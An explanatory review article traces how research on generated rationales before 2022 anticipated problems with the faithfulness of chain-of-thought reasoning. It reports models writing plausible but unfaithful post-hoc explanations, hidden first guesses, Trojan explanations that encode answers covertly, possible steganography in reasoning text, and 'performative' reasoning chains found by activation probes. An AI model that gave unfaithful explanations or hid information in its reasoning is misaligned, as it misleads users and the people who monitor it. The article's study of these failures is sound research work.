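# What research on generated rationales before 2022 anticipated about the faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning

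## What are generated rationales, chains of thought and faithfulness?

A rationale is an explanation that accompanies a machine-learning model's prediction. For example, a program that labels a film review "negative" might add "the acting was terrible". From about 2016, researchers built neural networks that write such explanations in ordinary language. They soon had to ask whether the explanations gave the real reasons, because a network can learn to write sensible justifications that play no part in its predictions. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. The question of faithfulness arose again in 2022 with *chains of thought*, the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before its final answer. The model uses both the question and the steps it has already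 written as input for everything it writes next.

An extractive rationale consists of words or sentences selected from the input, while a free-text rationale is new text that the model generates. Two datasets used in much of the work on free-text rationales show the difference most clearly.

### e-SNLI and CoS-E

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. The standard dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are existing image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020, *NILE*).

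*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations written by crowd workers, who saw each sentence pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote a sentence using those words. In one pair, the premise describes an adult in black who holds a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. An extractive rationale for "contradiction" might pick out "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The free-text rationale in the dataset is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", which supplies a link that neither sentence contains.

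Part of the motive was a known weakness of SNLI. A network that sees only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and graded the first 100 by hand. About 7 were correct, while the same kind of network got 66 of the 100 labels right. So a correct explanation is much harder to produce from these word cues than a correct label. But an explanation counts as correct if it is true of the two sentences, so a network could write a correct explanation and still choose its label from the word cues.

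The other task is commonsense question answering. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for the existing multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA and named the result CoS-E. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The free-text rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use this question to show a limitation of extractive rationales. The words the annotator highlighted in the question leave out at least one step needed to justify the answer, and the free-text rationale supplies it.

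CoS-E is much smaller than e-SNLI and of lower quality. Its first version has 7,610 training questions with three choices each, and its second has 9,741 with five, while e-SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs. A single annotator explained each CoS-E question. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found in *WT5?!* that many of these explanations made no sense. For example, for a question about what one fills with ink to print, with the answer "printer", the annotator's explanation was "health complications". Results on CoS-E therefore deserve more caution than results on e-SNLI, particularly when generated explanations are scored by how closely they match the human text.

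In both datasets, the annotators knew the right answer and argued for it. A network trained on their explanations learns how people justify correct answers, but nothing in the training data describes the network's own computation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about language models in general. A valid human explanation can still be unfaithful to a model, because the model may have relied on another good reason or on a spurious correlation.

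### The self-rationalizing model and the pipeline

Researchers arranged the answer and the rationale in two main ways.

- **Self-rationalizing model:** question → one model → answer and rationale
- **Pipeline:** question → first model → rationale → second model → answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues built both a self-rationalizing model and a pipeline from T5, a Google language model that takes text as input and produces text as output. The self-rationalizing model receives the question and the answer choices, then outputs the answer, the word "explanation" and the rationale, in that order. In the pipeline, the first model receives the same input but outputs only a rationale. The second model receives the rationale and the answer choices, without the question. In the hamburger example, it chooses between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" given only the rationale that a hamburger with friends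 usually indicates a good time. Researchers often describe pipelines as faithful by construction because the second model has no other input.

Both designs appear in the e-SNLI paper, as PredictAndExplain and ExplainThenPredict. In PredictAndExplain, one network generates the label first and then the explanation, conditioned on that label. ExplainThenPredict trains one network to write an explanation and another to predict the label from it. This second design requires that the label can be inferred from the explanation alone. In e-SNLI it usually can, and the second network correctly predicted 96.83% of the test labels this way. Camburu and colleagues warn that this does not hold in general. For example, "A woman is a person" could support entailment for one pair of sentences and contradiction for another.

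The pipeline in Rajani et al. is looser, because the second model reads the question as well as the generated explanation. This makes faithfulness harder to ensure, since the model can answer from the question and ignore the explanation. Rajani and colleagues reserved the word "reasoning" for explanations written before the prediction. They called explanations written from the predicted label "rationalization" and held that such text could not count as commonsense reasoning.

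### From bird captions to chains of thought, 2016 to 2022

Not all of the first systems were designed to give faithful explanations. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to name the species of a bird in a photograph, out of 200 species, and write a sentence explaining the label, for instance that a bird is a western grebe because of its long white neck, yellow beak and red eye. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model determines its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visual evidence fits the output. They chose justification because they thought people without a technical background would find it more useful. The network learned from descriptions of birds that had not been written as explanations, and it was rewarded when a separate classifier could identify the right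 species from its sentence alone. This training favors mentioning features that distinguish the species, whether or not the image classifier used them.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, took the extractive route and tied the rationale to the prediction. Their data were beer reviews with star ratings for appearance, smell and so on. A component called the generator selects words from the review, and a second component, the encoder, predicts the rating from the selected words only. For a five-star appearance rating the selection might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". No human rationales enter the training. Write *x* for the review, *y* for the true rating, and *z*ₜ = 1 if the generator selects word *t* and 0 if it does not. The two components then learn together to minimise the expected value of

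cost = ‖enc(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁‖*z*‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term penalises a wrong rating, so the selected words must be enough to predict the rating. The second penalises long selections. The third penalises switching between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. For appearance, about 96% of the selected words fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention weights. That figure measures agreement with people, while the argument for faithfulness is based on the design, in which the encoder receives only the selected words.

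A year later, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to free text in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They gathered about 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions, some from examination practice questions and some from crowd workers. One problem is to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards, and its solution is to divide the 6 pairs of kings by the 1,326 possible pairs of cards, which gives 1/221. Their network outputs a small program, one instruction at a time. Most instructions print a word, and others do arithmetic, such as computing the 1,326 from 52 and 2. Running the program prints the worked solution, and the network chooses an answer option only after that. Ling and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems, including the one for bird captions, which they think learned to produce plausible-sounding descriptions after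 the fact. They call their own rationale more faithful because it "gives rise to the answer", a claim that anticipates much of the later argument about chains of thought.

Most research nevertheless trained models to imitate human explanations, which e-SNLI and CoS-E supplied. By 2020 this had become very easy. Narang and colleagues needed no special architecture. They put the word "explain" in front of T5's input and trained it to write the label and then an explanation. They judged the free-text explanations by comparing them with human ones and asking crowd workers whether each generated explanation supported the label. They acknowledged that their training approach does not guarantee that the explanation gives the specific reasons for the prediction, and that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

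In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) proposed giving language models a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. Models of the time were bad at long addition and at predicting a program's output, and Nye and colleagues suggested that this was partly because a model performs a fixed amount of computation before it must commit to an answer. A scratchpad lets the model spend more computation on harder problems and refer back to partial results. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model first writes that 9 plus 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 makes 8, and then gives 86. Nye and colleagues mention that reading the scratchpad helped them find errors, but they present it as a way to compute, not as an explanation. In most of their experiments they trained models on such traces, and in some they only put a few examples in the prompt.

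Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, relied entirely on the prompt. They put a few solved examples, with the steps written out, before the question they wanted answered. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The written steps are that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, and the answer comes after them. The model then answers the new question in the same way. They called this a "chain of thought" rather than an "explanation" partly because explanations, in work by Narang and colleagues and others, typically come after the answer.

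Chain-of-thought prompting changed two things. First, the explanations no longer came from training a model on hundreds of thousands of human justifications for the same task. Wei and colleagues used eight written-out examples for most of their arithmetic tests, partly because large sets of good rationales are expensive to create. Second, the explanation became part of how the model computes its answer, and often made the answer more accurate. Neither change was wholly new, since the algebra system and the ExplainThenPredict pipeline already put the rationale first. But unlike in a strict pipeline, the model can still see the question when it answers. This is closer to the looser pipeline of Rajani and colleagues, except that a single model writes the explanation and gives the answer.

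So a chain of thought can still be a *post-hoc rationale*, an explanation produced after the answer was already settled. This possibility is obvious when the label comes before the explanation, as in the T5 system. It is harder to see in a chain of thought, where the steps come first, but the model could settle on an answer while processing the question and then write steps that lead to it. Wei and colleagues describe the chain as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached an answer, but they add that fully accounting for the computations behind an answer remains an open question.

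### Faithfulness, plausibility and matters of degree

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is older, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that the confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it leads the judge to believe something false about the model.

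It follows that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers also should not judge faithfulness by comparing an explanation with human-written ones, since these reflect what a model ought to do, and a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. Finding that explanations help people at a task is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons. By these standards, the usual evaluations of e-SNLI and CoS-E explanations measured plausibility, not faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain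 and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for extractive rationales, likewise scores agreement with human annotators separately from faithfulness.

What to measure instead is harder to say, because nobody has an agreed account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

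- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more to the reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently.

Each assumption is more useful for refuting an explanation method than for confirming one. Under the second assumption, for example, one pair of similar inputs with the same prediction but quite different explanations is enough to count against a method.

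Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it is too easy to show that an explanation is unfaithful. An explanation approximates the process it describes and leaves out information, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Every method therefore fails a strict yes-or-no standard, and they call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary between models, tasks or regions of the input, so a method might work for film reviews but not for question answering. The argument seems right, but it shows only that divergences exist, and anyone relying on an explanation also needs to know how common or serious they are. Jacovi and Goldberg also offer no formal scale of faithfulness, and they leave building one to the field as an open challenge.

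Chains of thought made a further distinction necessary. Siegel and colleagues separate *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the text to reflect the model's decision process, from *causal faithfulness*, which also requires the answer to depend on the text. An explanation written after the answer can still have explanatory faithfulness. In one of their tests on e-SNLI, the language model Llama 2 was given a sentence about three people riding in a carriage behind four horses. It classified the hypothesis that the horses were scrawny as neutral, with a probability of 75%. When the experimenters inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model changed its answer to contradiction, with a probability of about 94%, and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation included the word that had changed the answer.

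Causal faithfulness requires the text to come before the answer, so an explanation written after the label cannot be causally faithful. Experimenters can test for it by editing or removing steps in a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring it separately from explanatory faithfulness. More capable models may solve more tasks without writing out any steps, and it may then be difficult to make their answers depend on the text at all. Conversely, an answer could depend heavily on text that misleads a human reader, because the model uses words differently from people. This might arise through drift during training, or as steganography, where the text carries information that its ordinary meaning conceals.

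## Does writing the explanation before the answer make it the real reason?

An explanation can influence an answer only if the model writes it first, but writing it first does not guarantee any influence. Researchers also had reason to expect models to invent explanations because of how the models were trained and scored, and most of those reasons apply whichever comes first.

### Why researchers expected invented explanations

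Some designers openly set out to produce rationalizations. In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues wanted a program that plays the arcade game Frogger to explain its moves as a human player would. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of actions and remarks. The researchers used these to write a grammar that generates similar sentences, and they trained a translation network to produce a suitable sentence for each move. The network's input was the move and the state of the game before and after it. This input doesn't show why the program chose the move, so two programs that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would get the same explanation.

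On three versions of the game, the network's sentence fitted the grammar's rule for the situation 69% to 80% of the time. Always using the most common rule would have scored at most about 20%. This measures whether the explanation suits the situation, which was the aim. Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They noted that people sometimes lack conscious access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, which still gives listeners some insight. They expected users to find such explanations more satisfying, but thought more accurate methods might have to supplement them.

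Most later researchers did not have this aim, but their scoring favored the same result. A common score was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with human-written ones. Explanations from Camburu and colleagues' answer-first network, PredictAndExplain, scored 22.40, almost the same as one annotator's explanations scored against two others' (22.51). When the researchers graded the explanations by hand, only 34.68% of those that accompanied a correct label were correct, and they concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. Narang and colleagues later scored 33.7 on the same data, well above the human score, and suspected that their model had learned superficial patterns in the dataset's explanations. Crowd workers also accepted 90% of the model's explanations, compared with 78% of the human ones. Hand grading can catch false explanations that BLEU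 misses, but both methods measure only plausibility.

Models also learned to explain from very little data. When Narang and colleagues cut the number of training explanations on CoS-E to 100, the model's explanations remained about as good. A model trained on explanations only from e-SNLI also explained its answers on a second inference dataset, where raters judged 82% of the explanations correct. These results do not prove that the explanations were invented, because a model might learn from a few examples to report something it already represents internally. But the training rewarded explanations only for resembling human text. Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that a large model trained to label and to imitate explanations could become good at both without using the same information for each. Narang and colleagues had already warned that a model, "much like humans", could invent a reasonable-sounding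 explanation.

By 2023 the question had moved to chains of thought. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don’t Always Say What They Think*, listed several reasons not to expect these to be faithful by default, and the earlier work had anticipated most of them:

- **Training objectives do not reward a model for accurately reporting the reasons for its behavior.** This is the worry of Narang and Wiegreffe, extended to models that learn from text in general instead of from explanations for one task.
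- **Human explanations are incomplete.** e-SNLI had already shown this on a small scale. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 human explanations and found an error rate of 19.55% for entailment pairs, partly because annotators, who had an incentive to write little, often gave only one of several necessary points.
- **People can be wrong about their own thinking.** Turpin and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Ehsan and colleagues had started from the same observation and drawn nearly the opposite lesson. For them it showed that people accept rationalizations and that machines might as well offer them, while for Turpin and colleagues it meant that a model could learn unfaithfulness from its human examples.
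- **People often explain in order to persuade.** In their second paper on faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had warned against building persuasion into models. A user wants to understand a decision, and a system designed to be convincing will defend its wrong decisions too.
- **Training on human feedback may discourage faithful explanations.** In this kind of training, people's judgments of a model's responses determine what it learns to write, so it may learn explanations that merely look good.

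The last and newest reason is that human-feedback training made people's approval part of the objective, which strengthened the pressure toward plausible text. In 2020, crowd workers' approval was a score that researchers reported after training. Turpin and colleagues also mention that language models learn from authors with incompatible beliefs and may therefore behave inconsistently from one context to another. This was less of a concern for a model trained on a single set of explanations. These are all reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how often a given model's explanations are unfaithful.

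### Explaining first

Camburu and colleagues tried to make the answer depend on the explanation in a pipeline called ExplainThenPredict. Accuracy fell by about two points. PredictAndExplain labeled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 81.59% for a basic version of ExplainThenPredict and 81.71% for a version with attention, a mechanism that lets the network refer back to individual words. The explanations improved much more. In hand grading, the basic version scored 49.8% and the attention version 64.27%, compared with PredictAndExplain's 34.68%. They concluded that, for a small loss in performance, one could have more trust that a correct label came "for the right reasons".

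Writing the explanation first may not fully account for the better explanations. Camburu and colleagues tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy and ExplainThenPredict for the quality of its text, and the best result also required an attention mechanism. The conclusion about right reasons is even weaker. If only 64% of the explanations are correct, many correct labels must have come from explanations that were wrong or incomplete. For one sentence pair, the basic version correctly chose entailment but gave only one of the three reasons needed for it, arguably the easiest.

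The second network may predict the label without using the reasons in the explanation. Human explanations in e-SNLI often reveal the label by their wording. A typical one for entailment is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", and one for a neutral pair is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". A classifier could tell these two labels apart from "implies" and "does not imply" while ignoring the rest of each sentence. Camburu and colleagues found and replaced explanations that followed a rigid template, about 11% of the dataset, but explanations like these two remained. So a network's ability to recover almost all the labels from explanations alone does not show that it draws the inferences they describe.

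The guarantee looks firmer with extractive rationales, because the words come from the input and researchers know exactly which ones reach the predictor. Lei and colleagues had trained their generator and encoder together, which made training unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) separated the steps. They first trained a support model on the full texts to predict the label. They then scored each word's importance to that model, for instance by attention weights, and kept only the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. The kept text was between 10% and 30% of the original, depending on the dataset. Finally, they trained a new classifier that receives only the selected text.

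The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the support model. The final classifier receives only the text selected using those scores, so Jain and colleagues call the selection a faithful explanation even if that classifier is arbitrarily complex. Their guarantee identifies exactly which text the final classifier worked from, but it does not explain how the classifier used that text or why the earlier steps selected it.

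### The case against free-text pipelines

Wiegreffe and colleagues accepted that pipelines suit tasks where a passage of the input is enough to give the answer. They doubted that pipelines would work for commonsense questions and inference, where a rationale has to supply something the input lacks. To test this, they trained a T5 model to choose the answer from human-written rationales. They then gave it rationales from the human annotators, from a self-rationalizing model, and from the first stage of a pipeline, which had learned to write rationales without seeing the answers. They also trained a model that received both the question and the human rationale. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

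| What the answering model receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E, first version | CoS-E, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale from the pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Rationale from the self-rationalizing model | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Human rationale | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Human rationale and the question | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

On CoS-E, the pipeline's rationales pointed to the correct answer 8 to 9 points less often than the self-rationalizing model's. The gap on e-SNLI was small, perhaps because that dataset has far more training examples for each label. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that a model needs to learn from answers as well as rationales to write good rationales. In a pipeline, a poor rationale causes a wrong answer because the second stage has nothing to correct it with.

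The last two rows test whether a rationale is sufficient on its own. Adding the question raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on the first version of CoS-E and 12.21 on the second. People wrote these rationales, so poor generated text cannot explain the gains. People explaining an answer normally assume that the listener knows the question. Without the question, the second model has to guess what the remark about a hamburger with friends was meant to answer. The gain was smaller on e-SNLI because its annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

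This is good evidence that free-text pipelines perform badly, but not that they are unfaithful. A model that sees only a poor rationale and answers wrongly because of it has still used the rationale. The self-rationalizing model's higher scores also don't show that its rationales are the real reasons for its answers. It writes each rationale after choosing an answer, so it can write one to support that answer, and a rationale that simply restated the answer would score well on this test. Neither model's rationales helped much when added to the question. On the first version of CoS-E, compared with the question alone, adding the self-rationalizing model's rationales lowered accuracy by 6.21 points and adding the pipeline's lowered it by 12.11, while adding human rationales raised it by 21.26.

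Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the self-rationalizing design and tested whether its answers and rationales depend on the same parts of the input. They gave up the guarantee that the answer comes from the rationale, but they had another reason to think this guarantee was less useful than it seemed.

### The hidden first guess

The annotators of e-SNLI and CoS-E knew which answer their rationales had to support. The first stage of a pipeline learns to write similar rationales but receives only the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore argue that it must implicitly predict the label before it can explain it. They cite the *NILE* paper and Jacovi and Goldberg for the similar complaint that it is counterintuitive to write a rationale before deciding what it should explain. As an example, Wiegreffe and colleagues describe a dataset in which the same sentences are annotated for several tasks,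 such as identifying word senses and finding expressions that refer to the same person. A model that received only the sentence would have to write the same rationale for every task.

If this is right, the pipeline still produces a post-hoc rationale, but at an earlier stage. The first model reaches an answer by some unknown process and generates an argument for it, and the second model predicts the same answer from that argument. The final prediction does depend on the text, as intended, but the text doesn't explain how the first model reached its answer.

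The argument is strongest for rationales that defend an already known conclusion, and much weaker for calculations. A model can find the probability of drawing two kings by writing down the number of possible pairs and dividing, without having guessed 1/221 beforehand, and each line may produce a result it did not already have. The rationales in e-SNLI and CoS-E are almost all of the first kind, whereas chains of thought can be of either kind.

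Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways in which an extractive rationale can be the predictor's only input and still mislead the reader. In one, the *Trojan explanation*, the selected words encode the answer in a form that a reader would not notice. For example, the selector could highlight words near the beginning of a review to signal "positive" and near the end to signal "negative". The predictor could then get the answer from the positions and ignore the words themselves, while a reader would naturally assume that their meaning had mattered.

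To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict existing systems' decisions from the pattern of highlighting, with all the words removed. For the system of Lei and colleagues, the network was correct 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%. For the method of Jain and colleagues, the figures were closer to chance, at 54% and 35%. In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the systems' decisions from the length of the text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. These predictions were more accurate when the measurements came from the highlighted text than when they came from the full text.

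Jacovi and Goldberg say that this does not prove that the predictors use such signals. The pattern could also have a harmless cause, for instance if the verdict tends to appear in a different place in negative reviews. But the results show that the signals are available, and nothing in the training prevents a predictor from using them. A predictor could use the wording of e-SNLI's free-text explanations in the same way.

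The other failure is the *dominant selector*, which Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, while "disappointed" is a less reliable sign because people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and that people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. It passes on that word only when it has already classified a review as negative, so the predictor learns that the word always goes with a negative label. "Disappointed" is the predictor's only input, yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the system's answer to positive.

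Jacovi and Goldberg describe the result as a system that is advertised as selecting and then predicting, but has a hidden prediction step before the selection. Their example is hypothetical, and they do not show how often trained systems behave this way. But the method of Jain and colleagues includes this first prediction explicitly. Its support model learns the task from the full text, and the method then selects the words that mattered to that model's prediction.

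The proposed remedy, *predict-select-verify*, reverses the usual advice about order. The predictor first makes a decision from the full text. The selector then has to find words that would lead the same predictor to the same decision, and the last step checks that they do. Such a highlight is openly post-hoc, and it is presented only as sufficient evidence for the predictor to make that decision. The selector cannot use it to pass the predictor an answer covertly, because the answer is already fixed.

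The guarantee is modest, since a single word such as "nice" might pass the check for a long and mixed review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask why the model chose one label over another. In one example, a model put a business story about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology. Without the headline, it would have chosen business. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change its decision back to science and technology. A developer can learn something definite about the error from this, even though the explanation came after the answer.

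### Programs and sub-questions

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) soon made the same point about order in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They note that the model produces its reasoning before its answer, but that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". They don't treat post-hoc reasoning as necessarily unfaithful, and claim only that reasoning has fewer ways of being unfaithful when it is not post-hoc. To detect post-hoc reasoning, they cut chains of thought short and checked whether the answer changed.

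Other researchers returned to designing systems in which the answer has to depend on the explanation. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) use a language model to translate the question into a chain of symbolic steps, such as a Python program. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program, and its output is the answer. The interpreter is a stricter second stage than any neural network because it cannot use cues in the wording or background knowledge about the topic. Lyu and colleagues say that this guarantees a faithful explanation of the final answer.

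Turpin and colleagues object that the program may not faithfully explain the process that generated it. Suppose a user's question suggests that the answer is 24, and this leads the model to write a program that outputs 24. The program produces the answer, but a reader could study every line without learning about the suggestion. This is the same problem as Wiegreffe's hidden guess, except that an interpreter replaces the second model. Penn ASSET's project page, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists making the translation stage interpretable as an open challenge.

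Translation also reintroduces the practical faults of free-text pipelines. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless the translation also states that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Human readers fill in these facts without noticing, much as they fill in the question behind a CoS-E rationale. The survey adds that small translation mistakes can severely affect the result. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same weaknesses and a partial remedy, which is to translate the problem several times and take the most frequent answer. That may improve accuracy, but the answer then depends on a vote among several programs, so no single program fully explains it.

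*Logic-LM* (2023), another system of this type, guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition conflates whether the formulation is correct with whether the reasoning is faithful. If the formulation is wrong, the solver still derives its answer from it, so the steps accurately show how that answer arose, even though they solve a different problem. Even a correct formulation does not show what led the language model to write it.

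Other methods keep the reasoning in ordinary language but restrict what the model is given at each step. Lanham and colleagues report that Creswell and Shanahan (2022) had a language model choose statements from a text and then draw inferences from them in a separate context that left out the rest of the text. This closely resembles an extractive pipeline, and a dominant selector could likewise choose statements that suit a conclusion already reached. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into smaller questions and answer those. Lanham and colleagues report that this made the reasoning more faithful by two of their tests, which measure how often the final answer changes when they shorten the reasoning or insert mistakes into it.

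Turpin and colleagues see promise in such methods because they limit the cues that could bias each step. When a model answers a small factual question in isolation, its input doesn't include the hint from the original prompt. But the hint was in its input when it chose the smaller questions, and Lanham and colleagues caution that post-hoc reasoning may affect all these methods. Restricting the later steps reduces the opportunities for unfaithfulness there, which makes the first step the place to look for it.

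### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Wiegreffe and colleagues inferred the hidden guess from the nature of the task. Researchers can now look for it more directly by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the internal values the model computes as it processes text). If a probe can predict the model's final answer from the activations at the start of a chain of thought, then information about that answer was present before the model wrote the steps.

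Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. At many points in each chain, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to respond at once. They also used a third model, a monitor, to check whether the text so far had indicated an answer. They call a chain *performative* when the probe or the forced answer reveals the model's final choice well before the text does.

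The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% at the start and never fell below that. In one of these chains, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

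On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods by contrast started near chance and improved as the chain went on. To compare the datasets, Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed along the chain. A value near zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1 the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the contrast was weaker, 0.435 against 0.227, so even its chains on hard questions were partly performative. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which store less knowledge, the answer to an MMLU question generally became readable later in the chain.

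Some of the text also tracked real changes. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization were about half as common in the chains with constant high confidence as in the others. In one example, the probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until the chain turned to how Python 3 differs, and then the text and the probe's prediction switched together. The timing was not usually this close, and across models and datasets Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether the activations shifted before or after the text did.

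A probe may detect an answer before the model has settled on it. It might be finding information that the model is not yet using, or a preference that later steps would overturn. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to Boppana and colleagues. In its experiments on arithmetic with carried digits, the answer that the model would have given if asked changed considerably during the chain and usually became stably correct only near the end. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that researchers need to separate signs of the final answer from signs of whatever the model is about to write next. These cautions matter less for the MMLU result, because there the answers that the model gave when forced to answer agreed with the probe. Boppana and colleagues also found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as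 the probe reached 95% confidence cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of the later steps had done little for the answer.

Changing a model's activations and observing its behavior gives better evidence of a decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models choose whether to call an external tool. A probe could read the choice with high confidence before the reasoning, sometimes before the model had produced a word of it. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the opposite choice, the behavior changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new choice. This is evidence of the hidden first guess in a modern system, though only for a simple choice of action, and the low end of that range means the text may also affect the choice.

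When a problem needs many steps in sequence, a model can guess the answer before writing the chain but cannot compute it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that the short pass that produces the final answer after the chain cannot add multi-step work, so that work must already be in the chain. The pass before the chain is also short, so the same reasoning applies to it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps influence a model's answers to mathematics problems. They had the model continue from each step 50 times and counted how often it reached a given answer. In 61% of a small Qwen3 model's responses with thinking mode on, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the problems were effectively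 solved before the response began, but the result doesn't establish that. Every continuation contained its own reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would get the same result.

The figures for wrong answers are easier to interpret. Models without thinking mode were locked into their wrong answer from the start in 1% to 3% of cases, and the thinking model in 12.4%, so most errors developed during the reasoning. It was also hard to tell from a step's wording how much it influenced the answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

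## How did deletion tests for rationales turn into truncation tests for chains of thought?

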